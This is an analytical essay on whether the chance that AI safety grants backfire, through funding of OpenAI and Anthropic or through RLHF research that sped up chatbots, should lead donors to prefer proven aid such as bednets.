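# Should the risk that AI safety funding does harm lead donors to prefer proven aid?

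## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to stop advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, including human extinction. Philanthropy pays for a good part of it. Some donors who take the danger seriously decline to give because they suspect that their money could add to it. A grant might, for example, help an AI company get started or lead to a technique that makes AI systems more powerful. This suspicion is the basis of an argument for giving to health and poverty programmes instead. The usual examples are insecticide-treated bednets and mass deworming, which researchers have studied in randomized trials and which proponents of the argument say almost never leave people worse off.

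### What the money buys

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026, according to rough estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. My Research Connect's grants listing, *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, says the grants go to technical research on making AI systems controllable and trustworthy, to governance and policy work, and to "capacity building". Capacity building mostly means training and recruiting people. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invites work on law, international coordination and strategic analysis, and offers to fund organisations' general running costs as well as single projects.

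The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, pooled donations for speculative projects, mainly in AI safety. EA Funds, which ran the fund and is now closing it, says it has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or roughly $43,000 each. Linch (2023), a manager of the fund, listed some of them in an appeal for donations written with a colleague, Caleb Parikh. One grant of $200,000 paid for computing time and stipends at a new research group in Cambridge working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Another, of $316,000, paid for an eight-week programme that paired promising researchers with mentors. A third, of $72,000, paid for a retreat for the winners of a research contest.

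Bednet charities buy nets treated with insecticide and help distribute them, usually free, in places where malaria is common. The net keeps mosquitoes off people while they sleep, and the insecticide kills many that land on it. Deworming programmes give tablets against parasitic worms to all the children in a school or district without first testing each child, because the drugs are very cheap and testing costs more.

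At least one donor, Coefficient Giving, divides its budget between these causes. EA Funds notes that it has raised its 2026 support for the recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose recommendations include bednet programmes, from $175 million to $1 billion. The *Bulletin* expects Coefficient Giving to spend about $1 billion on AI safety in the same year.

### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

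1. A grant meant to reduce the dangers of AI has a substantial chance of doing net harm.
2. That harm could be large.
3. Proven aid rarely does net harm, and its worst plausible outcome is small.
4. A donor facing such a choice should prefer the option whose worst outcome is small.

So the donor should fund proven aid.

The first three premises are factual claims, and evidence is relevant to them even when it cannot settle them. The fourth is a claim about how to choose, and someone could accept the first three and still reject it.

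One potential donor reasoned at least part of the way along these lines. Commenting on the 2023 appeal for the Long-Term Future Fund, they wrote, "I would wire you guys 300-400K today if I wasn't still worried" by the theory that "AI Safety is actually a front for funding advancement of AI capabilities". The commenter thought it a "quixotic task" to find out how true the theory was, but it seemed "at least kind of true", so they withheld the money. The gift would have been large for a fund trying to raise about $2.7 million over six months. Open Philanthropy had also promised to add two dollars to every dollar from the public, up to a limit, so the fund may have lost as much as $1.2 million.

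The commenter's theory claims more than the argument needs. Calling AI safety a front suggests that somebody is using it as cover, but the first premise only requires that well-meant grants sometimes do harm. The comment also doesn't mention bednets. A donor who only wants to avoid doing harm can leave the money in the bank. Preferring proven aid requires the third premise and a wish to do some good with the money.

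Linch, answering in a personal capacity, conceded much of the commenter's point, writing "I sure can't convince you that donating to us is definitely net positive" and adding that such a claim would be untrue. But Linch took the harm that people in the field had probably done in the past as "an argument for being much more careful going forwards", and thought those who gave up on AI because of it were mistaken. The two more or less agreed that the gift might do harm, but disagreed about what a donor should do in that case, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

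### Uncertainty about direction, and what counts as harm

The commenter had *sign uncertainty*, which means not knowing whether an action's total effect is good or bad. This is different from not knowing how large the effect is. Someone who gives $100,000 for bednets may not know whether the gift will save ten lives or thirty, but can still be fairly sure that it will save some.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the grant, and both harm and benefit have to be measured against it. It is often hard to establish. Linch warns that any given project on the appeal's list of highlights had a fairly high chance of finding money elsewhere. If another funder would have paid for the same mentoring programme, the programme's results, good or bad, are mostly not the donor's doing. The donor instead changed what the other funder did with the money it saved.

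A grant *backfires* when the outcome is worse than if it had not been made. A grant that achieves nothing has only failed, which is much more common in AI safety. EA Funds tells prospective donors to its Transformative AI Fund, a successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, to expect that "most grants will return little or nothing" and that an occasional great success will make up for the rest. This is no evidence for the first premise, because a failed grant leaves nobody worse off than if the donor had kept the money. But the money could have gone to something else, and if it would otherwise have bought bed nets, somebody may die who would have lived. Failed grants therefore count against AI safety in any comparison of what the two causes achieve on average.

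It can be hard to tell a grant that fails from one that backfires. Another commenter on the appeal listed ways a research grant could backfire, and the first was work that looks promising but comes to nothing, while occupying researchers who would have gone into other areas. That grant merely failed if judged by its own output, but it backfired in the sense that the field ended up behind where it would have been without the grant.

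An option has a *bounded downside* when its worst plausible outcome is small relative to its expected benefit, meaning the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The worst plausible outcome is usually little more than the loss of the money, but an option with a bounded downside can still go wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%. A donor can pay for a safety programme that has a 60% chance of lowering this to 8% and a 40% chance of raising it to 11%. Or the donor can pay for aid that brings a small, certain benefit and leaves the risk at 10%. These numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and an ordinary grant would change the risk by far less than a percentage point.

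| What the donor funds | Probability | Chance of catastrophe afterwards | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety programme, and it helps | 60% | 8% | 2 points lower |
| Safety programme, and it backfires | 40% | 11% | 1 point higher |
| Safety programme, on average | | 9.2% | 0.8 points lower |
| Aid | 100% | 10% | none, plus a small certain benefit |

The average comes from weighting each result by its probability: 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 11% = 4.8% + 4.4% = 9.2%.

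In this example the first three premises all hold. A 40% chance of harm is substantial, and the harm is large. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, raising its probability by one percentage point in a world of about 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The programme's downside is not bounded in the sense above, because its worst result (1 point) is bigger than its expected benefit (0.8 points). Aid is safe by assumption.

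The programme is still good on average. A donor who goes by expected value will fund it unless the aid is worth more than a cut of 0.8 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe. If the aid is worth more, the donor should fund the aid, but comparing the averages is enough to reach that conclusion without a special argument about backfire. The argument matters only where the AI grant has the better average, and there the first three premises do not establish the conclusion without the fourth.

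The fourth premise also has to be fairly strong. Many people would accept it as a tie-breaker, so that a donor choosing between two options that are equally good on average should take the one that cannot do much damage. But the programme in the example is better on average, so a tie-breaker gives no reason to reject it. To choose bednets instead, the donor must be willing to give up some expected benefit to avoid a chance of doing harm, and the premise does not specify how much. The amount can hardly be unlimited. If the chance of backfire were 1% instead of 40%, with everything else the same, the programme would reduce the expected figure from 10% to 8.03%, and a rule that still forbade it would seem too cautious. Defenders of the premise might appeal to risk aversion, to distrust of probabilities that are largely guesses, or to the idea that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent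 it. These grounds need not justify giving up the same amount of expected benefit.

Some of the people who know the field best accept that AI safety funding could do harm but reject the conclusion that donors should therefore prefer proven aid. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and now works on AI safety. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, quotes him calling it "a great cause to work in" and also saying that he has to live with the possibility that his own impact will turn out negative. These statements are consistent if he is judging the cause by its average outcome.

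### Bad bets, bad luck and the next dollar

If the donor in the example funds the safety programme and it backfires, raising the chance of catastrophe to 11%, the grant has turned out badly. It may still have been a good bet, because a bet has to be judged on what the donor could know beforehand. A programme with a 60% chance of lowering the risk only to 9.5% and a 40% chance of raising it to 11% would be a bad bet. The expected risk is 10.1%, slightly worse than doing nothing, so funding it would be a mistake even if it happened to work. Both programmes are more likely to help than to harm, so the probability of backfire alone is not enough to tell the good bet from the bad one.

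Harm from AI safety funding is also hard to detect, because nobody can observe whether the risk of catastrophe is 8% or 11%. People can observe only whether a catastrophe happens, and even at 11% it is far more likely not to. A donor whose programme backfired will therefore probably see the same thing as a donor whose programme worked. A malaria trial can compare sickness and death in villages with and without nets. But to judge whether an AI safety grant did harm, people have to reconstruct what it caused (who was hired, what they published, which company used the result), and their reconstructions differ.

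Judging the field as a whole raises the same difficulties. Schmied very tentatively puts the probability that AI safety work has been net positive so far at "maybe 60%". That estimate covers the field's entire record, including the part that safety-minded people played in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, whereas the 60% in the example is the chance that one new programme will help.

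The field's record to date and the effect of the next donation can differ in either direction. If one or two enormous mistakes caused most of the harm, the field could be net negative so far even though the typical grant did good, and a donor who can recognise that sort of mistake has little reason to worry about funding a research stipend. The record could also be good while the next dollar is not, because the best projects already have money and new funds go to weaker ones. This second possibility deserves some weight now because funding is growing so fast. The *Bulletin* estimates that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, will direct about $350 million to AI safety in 2026, up from $60 million the year before. Grants made at that pace may not resemble the earlier ones on which the field's record is based.

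The record is still evidence about how well these funders judge their own projects and how bad their worst errors can get. But a donor deciding today can only choose among the grants available now, so the first premise has to be true of those grants. Past harm supports the premise only to the extent that the new grants share whatever made the old ones go wrong.

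## Grants and investments that helped AI companies start

The most serious charge against AI safety funders is that they helped build the companies now competing to make the most powerful AI systems. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (Remmelt, 2023) lists the main payments. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, put seed money into DeepMind. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI. Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested in Anthropic. Nobody disputes these payments, but people disagree about what the companies would have done without them.

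### The grant to OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it was giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years as general support, which OpenAI could spend as it saw fit. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger arrangement.

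Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It wanted to be close to any company that was openly trying to build transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale) and had the researchers to do it. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the best fits. It hoped to get more alignment research done, make such research a respectable career, and have a voice in policy questions. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. The grant was much larger than Open Philanthropy's others in the field because it reasoned that, if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, a company at the front of the research would probably have far more influence on the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy said it was generally willing to spend a lot on a fairly small chance of a very large effect.

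Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its technical advisers to judge which companies led the field, and at least two of those advisers worked at one of the companies. These ties don't show that the grant was a bad bet.

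Open Philanthropy did not list faster AI progress among the possible downsides of supporting OpenAI. It knew that most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art, but still expected general support to be "likely beneficial on its own". Its main strategic reservation was about openness. OpenAI had at first stressed distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might reduce the risks or increase them, for instance if some breakthroughs had to stay secret to prevent misuse.

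Open Philanthropy also left acceleration out of the questions it planned to ask later. It would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading groups, and how far the two organisations agreed on the main issues. After three years it would ask whether OpenAI looked like a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping to make it one. An answer to that last question could have taken acceleration into account.

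The grant's main benefit and its main possible harm both grew with OpenAI's success. If OpenAI had faded, a seat on its board would have been worth little, and speeding it up slightly would have hurt nobody. Instead, OpenAI became one of the most important companies in the world, so the possible benefit and the possible harm both became very large.

### Whether OpenAI needed the money

In an online discussion of what the board seat had achieved, a commenter on the funder's side reported checking correspondence from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. The commenter put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". That is surely right, since OpenAI had been running for more than a year when it received the grant. But most critics make a weaker claim. As another participant put it, without Open Philanthropy, OpenAI would have had less money or accepted worse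 terms from somebody else, and would have moved more slowly as a result.

The commenter didn't accept this either, arguing that with less money OpenAI would most likely have held its next fundraising and created its for-profit arm sooner than 2019, when it did both. Alternatively, OpenAI's first backers might have given more, since they had spoken of up to $1 billion between them. The commenter hoped that Open Philanthropy had slowed things down. On this account, it is unclear even whether the money sped OpenAI up or slowed it down. It may have paid for extra research, but it may also have delayed OpenAI's turn to commercial investors, who could supply far more than $10 million a year.

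One year's instalment of the grant would have covered nearly a third of OpenAI's expenses in 2017. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, about a quarter of its functional expenses, so its total was roughly $32 million. How much the grant sped up the research depends on how easily OpenAI could have found the same sum elsewhere.

One critic compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing an extremely impressive model. A company with no other money that receives $30 million gets 30 draws, and its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The grant is worth less to a company that has money already:

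| Other money available | Chance of success without the grant | Added by the extra $30 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 26 percentage points |
| $100 million | 63% | 9.5 percentage points |
| $1 billion | more than 99.99% | about 0.001 percentage points |

The critic acknowledged that the increase would be small if OpenAI could draw on much more than $30 million. The model also leaves out timing, and an earlier breakthrough could do harm even if one was certain to come eventually.

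The commenter called the urn a bad analogy. As a director of Vicarious, an AI company that did pure research for most of its history, they had seen investors put in money because they liked the story and saw modest progress. OpenAI would have needed only enough progress to raise another $30 million, which is much less than a breakthrough worth a billion. This is a reasonable point about fundraising, but it doesn't really refute the model. It gives a reason to think OpenAI was in one of the lower rows of the table.

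Some evidence supports the critics. By one account of Microsoft's decision to invest $1 billion in 2019, Bill Gates was the last senior sceptic, and a small group of OpenAI researchers won him over that April by demonstrating an enlarged version of GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early language models. If the deal depended on that result, an OpenAI with less money might not have had it ready in time. But it might equally have found another investor, or shown Gates the same thing six months later. The most plausible harm is that funding spared OpenAI a delay of that sort, and nobody in these exchanges produced evidence that would settle how long the delay would have been.

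### What the board seat bought

The benefits are no easier to establish. The same commenter said Karnofsky made room for safety concerns on the board and urged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but conceded that it is hard to show what one director changed. Another participant recalled an Open Philanthropy staff member saying that the board seat had led to good changes she couldn't describe because of a non-disclosure agreement. If so, outsiders can't check the best evidence for the grant.

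Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to launch Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Some critics take this as proof that the board seat achieved nothing lasting. A defender replied that prediction markets had shown a real chance that Altman's removal would last, and that critics would have judged the grant differently if it had. Both could be right, because the seat may have been a good bet even though it turned out badly.

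Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, took the most favourable view. Replying to Remmelt in 2023, months before Altman's dismissal, he called the grant quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had made, compared with what would have happened without it. He thought Open Philanthropy had bought influence over OpenAI cheaply, and that this influence had already made the company put more emphasis on alignment. The main danger he saw was that the grant had acted as an endorsement, leading people who worried about AI to take jobs at OpenAI, where their work then did harm. He guessed that their presence had been good on balance.

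Nick Laing, another participant, objected that Greenblatt had passed over the most important danger, acceleration. Laing thought the grant could be strongly net negative even if it contributed only 0.001% to speeding up the race between AI companies. Greenblatt replied that making the race 0.001% faster would be an amazingly good trade if the grant also made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. He added that this result was sensitive to the numbers and that the true speed-up was probably "way, way more than 0.001%".

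If transformative AI is twenty years away, speeding it up by 0.001% brings it forward by less than two hours, and it is hard to see how anyone could refuse a 5% shift in a leading company's priorities because of so small a speed-up. Laing liked the argument but said he would refuse if the speed-up were perhaps 0.1%, or about a week on the same assumption, because that seemed to him to do more harm than a 5% shift would do good. He also said he was unsure enough that a decent counterargument could reverse his view.

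Greenblatt then made a much larger estimate for people with effective altruist motives who worked at OpenAI. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, and many AI safety funders and researchers belong to it.) He guessed that they had brought forward the development of advanced AI by something like six months to three years, and noted that most people he talked to would give a lower figure. He thought the effect of the $30 million was tiny by comparison. Most of the effective altruists at OpenAI would have joined or stayed without the grant.

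Laing replied that if the speed-up was close to that big, the grant looked even worse. The arithmetic gives him some support. A week is about 4% of six months and less than 1% of three years, so the grant would have passed Laing's threshold if its endorsement accounted for even that small a share of the staff's effect. Greenblatt can accept this and still defend the grant, because the same staff also brought influence and safety research, which he thought outweighed the harm. But that defence rests almost entirely on how much good the staff's presence did, and the money hardly matters to it.

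The evidence that the grant had helped was also open to dispute. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured so far for alignment over the next four years, and one participant said the grant therefore appeared to have helped. Another pointed out that the computing power used to train AI models had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate it would grow more than 300-fold in four years, so a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 amount. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to use the promised computing power.

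Karnofsky assessed the grant himself on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that, other things being equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also set some good precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He did not accept that the grant was net negative, but added, "but I don't know". His overall rating is unclear because the key sentence in the published transcript is garbled. It could mean that he counted the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones, or only that he did not count it among the worse. He was also judging his own decision about a company to which he had family ties.

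He described more clearly how Open Philanthropy handled such risks. It tried hard to find the downsides before making a big decision, because he thought it irresponsible to enter a field on a theory that a little more research would have shown to be wrong. If the upsides still seemed larger, it generally went ahead. "Our goal is not to avoid harm at all costs," he said. By that standard, the strongest complaint is that Open Philanthropy announced a grant of this size to a leading AI research company without mentioning the risk of acceleration. It may have considered that risk privately, and doing so might not have changed the decision.

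### DeepMind and Anthropic

Tallinn's investments followed a similar but less formal plan. Around 2008 he came to think that advanced AI could threaten humanity, and he bought into DeepMind, a London company that Google later acquired, partly to be near the people building it. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* quotes him as saying that he tries to invest in AI companies simply to be around and talk to people. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he said in 2023 that he had wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". By then he thought the strategy had failed, and he complained that people who worried about AI in private were avoiding any public step to deal with the problem.

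By that time Tallinn had also backed Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other researchers founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI over disagreements about safety. Tallinn was among the first people they approached, and he led the first funding round of $124 million, in which Moskovitz also took part. Singh reports in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* that Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of FTX, led a $580 million round in 2022.

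Anthropic's founders hoped to start a "race to the top", in which competitors would have to match the company's safety practices. Critics reply that it soon joined the race to build more capable models. In 2023 it was telling investors that it planned to spend about a billion dollars over eighteen months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. CzechCrunch reports that Tallinn thinks it is great to have a company so focused on safety, but that he also calls it proliferation, the further spread of the technology he fears.

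Some critics also blame DeepMind's early backers for the companies that followed. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google's control of DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders distrusted Altman's control of OpenAI, so whoever helped DeepMind start may have helped set off two more competitors. This account is plausible, but a backer who is blamed for Anthropic's effect on the race should also get some credit for its safety research. Nobody could have foreseen most of this when DeepMind was looking for seed money.

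In a 2025 exchange with a critic of Anthropic, Tallinn defended his policy, which he summed up roughly as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that prominent founders have no trouble raising money and that, without him, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better price for the company. His giving grows with his wealth, and it is needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when shares in AI companies do best. If venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic anyway, his investment changed who owned part of the company but had little effect on what it did, and profits that would have gone to a venture capitalist can go to charity.

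According to Singh, individual investors dominated Anthropic's early rounds, and no venture-capital firm led one until 2023, when several such firms were still more interested in OpenAI. A critic could conclude that venture capitalists were not ready to invest in 2021. Tallinn says the founders chose investors like him because they did not want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. The investment record fits both explanations, so it does not prove Tallinn right. However, his critic eventually conceded that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists at the time.

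If Tallinn's explanation is correct, he and Moskovitz gave Anthropic a start with less pressure to make money, which other investors could not easily have done. He also thought it plausible, though unclear, that being able to point to safety-minded investors helped the company recruit. These effects might be good or bad, but they are not zero, and the claim that the founders could have found the money elsewhere does not account for them.

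Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic for similar reasons. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the danger, and he expected that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn told his critic that concern about signalling approval had made him hesitate too, but he could not see that the world would obviously be better if he had declined. In the same exchange, he said that "sign uncertainty sucks" and that it comes up repeatedly when the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he makes many of his grants, debates what to support.

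FTX's investment is much harder to defend. In 2022 FTX put in about $500 million, roughly four times the first round, for non-voting shares that gave it no formal say in how Anthropic behaved. The profits did not go to safety work either, as FTX collapsed later that year and its bankruptcy estate sold the shares. The remaining defence is that somebody else would have invested the money. That is harder to assume for $500 million in 2022 than for $124 million in 2021, because the next round, led by a venture-capital firm, raised $450 million and did not come until 2023.

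### What the stakes have earned

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, which allows rough figures to be put on the second half of Tallinn's policy. CzechCrunch, citing *Forbes* estimates, reports that he invested about $60 million in all and that his stake was worth $15.6 billion at the offer price, about 260 times what he invested. Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* cautions that he has not disclosed his exact holding. The estimated value of the stake would pay for more than fifteen years of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at the 2026 rate.

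Tallinn's Anthropic stake has not paid for anything yet. Like other early shareholders, he cannot sell for several months after the listing, and Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that the price fell below the offer price within days. His philanthropy so far has come from other sources and is far smaller than the stake. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, though Tallinn says about half of his giving does not appear in that list. He admitted in 2025 that being unable to sell was a big constraint, and that his policy works less well if transformative AI comes very soon. In that case, the money could arrive too late to influence the critical decisions.

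Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, own no part of OpenAI, since their foundation's $30 million was a gift. They moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to direct any large return to philanthropy and partly to avoid appearing to have a conflict of interest. Forbes India's *Change agents* put the shares' value at about $500 million in November 2025. Anthropic's most recent funding round had then valued the company at $183 billion, and the listing valued it at around $1.5 trillion. The shares could now be worth a few billion dollars if the couple kept them and later rounds did not dilute them too much.

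Anthropic's founders have promised far more. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion at the offer price. In February 2026, when Anthropic was worth $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same pledges at $37.8 billion, already nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had given away. But the founders can withdraw their pledges, as Dagens PS points out, and they don't have to spend the money on AI safety, so some of it may buy bednets instead. Charities that work on global health and animal welfare hope for a share, and the philosopher Peter Singer told KSL that he sees a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty.

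The early investors cannot take credit for these pledges and also be excused on the ground that Anthropic would have found the money anyway. If it would have, the founders would have become rich without Tallinn, so he can claim only the returns on his own shares and not the founders' $112 billion. If it would not have, he can claim much of the founders' giving too, but he must then accept a similar share of the blame for whatever Anthropic has added to the race.

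Even the smaller claim depends on what the money buys. Suppose Tallinn eventually spends $10 billion on safety and his investment brought dangerous AI forward by a week. The trade was good if $10 billion can reduce the risk by more than an extra week of preparation would have. People who think that safety research is short of money, and that the companies would have moved at much the same speed anyway, will approve of it. Those who think only a halt to AI development would help will approve only if the money goes towards a halt, and at least one of these critics doubts that Anthropic's wealthy donors will fund one.

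### Mechanize and the people a grant supports

A grant can also help an AI company start without any of the money going to it. Open Philanthropy was one of the main funders of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, such as growth in the computing power used to train models. In 2025, three former Epoch researchers founded Mechanize, a company whose stated aim is to automate all work. The grants had paid for research that many people concerned about AI risk found useful, but they had also given the future founders an income, colleagues and a reputation in the field.

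The share of Mechanize's effect that should count against those grants depends on how much they raised the chance that the company would be founded. Suppose its founders would have had a 30% chance of starting something similar without their years at Epoch AI, and a 40% chance with them. The grants then account for ten percentage points, and a funder judging the decision in advance should count a tenth of the expected harm from such a company. These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to defend. The founders might have learned the same things at a university or an AI company. A funder would also have to weigh the expected harm against the value of everything else Epoch AI produced.

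Open Philanthropy chose to back OpenAI and could ask what it was likely to do with the money. A funder has much less control over what researchers do after they leave a grantee, and it cannot put a director on the board of a company that does not exist yet. It can ask applicants about their plans and views, but people change their minds. A rule against funding anyone who might join or start an AI company would exclude most people who can do technical safety research.

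### Whose doing it was

Comparing a grant with what would have happened without it is an awkward test when several funders are ready to pay. Suppose a company needs $100 million and three investors would each provide the whole sum. If any one of them refuses, the company still starts, so each can truthfully say that their money made no difference. Yet if all three refuse, the company does not start. Tallinn accepted that the criticism of his investment was fair if one judges policies that many similar people follow, rather than one person's act. But he replied that venture capitalists would have invested in his place, and that they were not going to follow a policy that safety funders agreed among themselves.

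The single-donor view is right for an individual deciding what to do with $10,000, because that donor does not control what the others do. It suits Coefficient Giving less well, because Coefficient Giving provides a large part of the field's money and others follow its judgement, so it is in effect choosing for several of the investors in the example at once.

The money is the easiest part of these grants to replace, so funders have the best excuse for it. An endorsement from people known to worry about AI had value to OpenAI and Anthropic because few others could give it. Greenblatt's rough estimates support this, since he attributes a speed-up of months or years to the staff and almost none to the $30 million. Asking engineers who joined OpenAI and Anthropic in their early years whether the funders' backing influenced them would reveal more about how much harm the funders did than tracing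 how the companies spent the cash.

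## Safety research that also made AI systems more capable

Donors fund research as well as companies, and research can also do harm. A *capabilities externality* is a side effect of safety work that helps make AI systems more powerful. These effects are hard to avoid because an AI system that doesn't follow instructions is both unsafe and a bad product. Fixing that fault makes the system easier to control and to sell, and the sales help pay for a more powerful successor.

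The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. Researchers who worried about AI risk did much to develop it, and OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all used it to build chatbots.

### How human feedback trains a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This makes it fluent and knowledgeable, but doesn't teach it to answer questions. Given "What is the capital of Kenya?", it may continue with more quiz questions, because text that begins that way often does. In January 2022, OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that it had retrained in three stages to follow instructions.

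1. Contractors called labelers wrote good answers to a sample of requests, and the model learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model produced several answers to each request, and labelers ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate "reward model", which gives any answer a score.
3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

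The reward model turns rankings into scores by treating the chance that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B as a function of the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the labelers' choices.

The third stage also penalizes the model more the further its answers drift from those it would have given after the first stage. Without this penalty, the model tends to give strange answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

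Alignment researchers liked RLHF because people can often recognise a good answer even though nobody can write down a formula for one. Its obvious weakness is that people reward what looks right to them, and they can't judge work they don't understand. Several of the researchers therefore saw RLHF as a first step towards "scalable oversight", ways of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided.

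### From alignment research to ChatGPT

Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) traces how this research fed into the leading AI companies' products. Ngo worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, and includes himself among the people he criticises.

Around 2018, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI and Jan Leike at DeepMind each had a proposal for scalable oversight. In Ngo's account, their engineering work soon had little to do with the proposals. They and their colleagues used human feedback to teach AI systems simple behaviours in toy environments, then applied the method to language models in a series of papers that led to InstructGPT. Ngo thinks a far-sighted person who only wanted more capable AI would have done very little differently.

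The research also gave people a reason to build bigger models. The journalist Karen Hao, whom Ngo quotes, reports that Dario Amodei told her in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for a "meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving recalled that the researchers struggled to get models to obey instructions and then thought, "let's just make the language models stronger". Amodei later led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 processors. Ngo believes Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company.

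By 2021 another group at OpenAI was building WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Several alignment researchers joined, apparently because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used much of WebGPT's code and some of InstructGPT's techniques. A researcher who had been on the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Ngo considers ChatGPT's launch one of the events that most accelerated AI, because it drew many billions of dollars into the field.

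Irving had by then moved to DeepMind, where he convinced his new colleagues that they were falling behind. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had expected training with human feedback to fail because it seemed too easy. He said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." In its first paper, Anthropic presented a general-purpose assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing an assistant to have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer.

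A researcher at any of these companies could say that somebody else would have built a chatbot anyway. Ngo replies that it would most likely have been another group of safety researchers with the same excuse. These researchers were in the same position as the investors in the last section, each of whom could truthfully say that the others would have paid.

One episode supports the excuse. Anthropic reportedly had a usable version of Claude before ChatGPT came out, but held it back for fear of speeding up the race. A commenter on Ngo's history had heard this from several people and from Amodei, but wanted confirmation from somebody with less at stake. If the story is true, one company's restraint did not prevent the chatbot boom, and Anthropic may have given up the public influence that OpenAI gained by going first. Safety researchers at all three companies might have achieved more by holding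 back together, but nobody organised this.

### How much human feedback mattered

Christiano has defended his work on RLHF in writing. Ngo quotes him as saying that the effect of ChatGPT "would have been very similar" if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. If he is right, supervised learning, the first of the three stages, would have been enough, and research on the other two did little to cause the boom.

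As evidence against this, Ngo cites OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion, more than 100 times as many. This suggests that retraining a model can substitute for a great deal of computing power.

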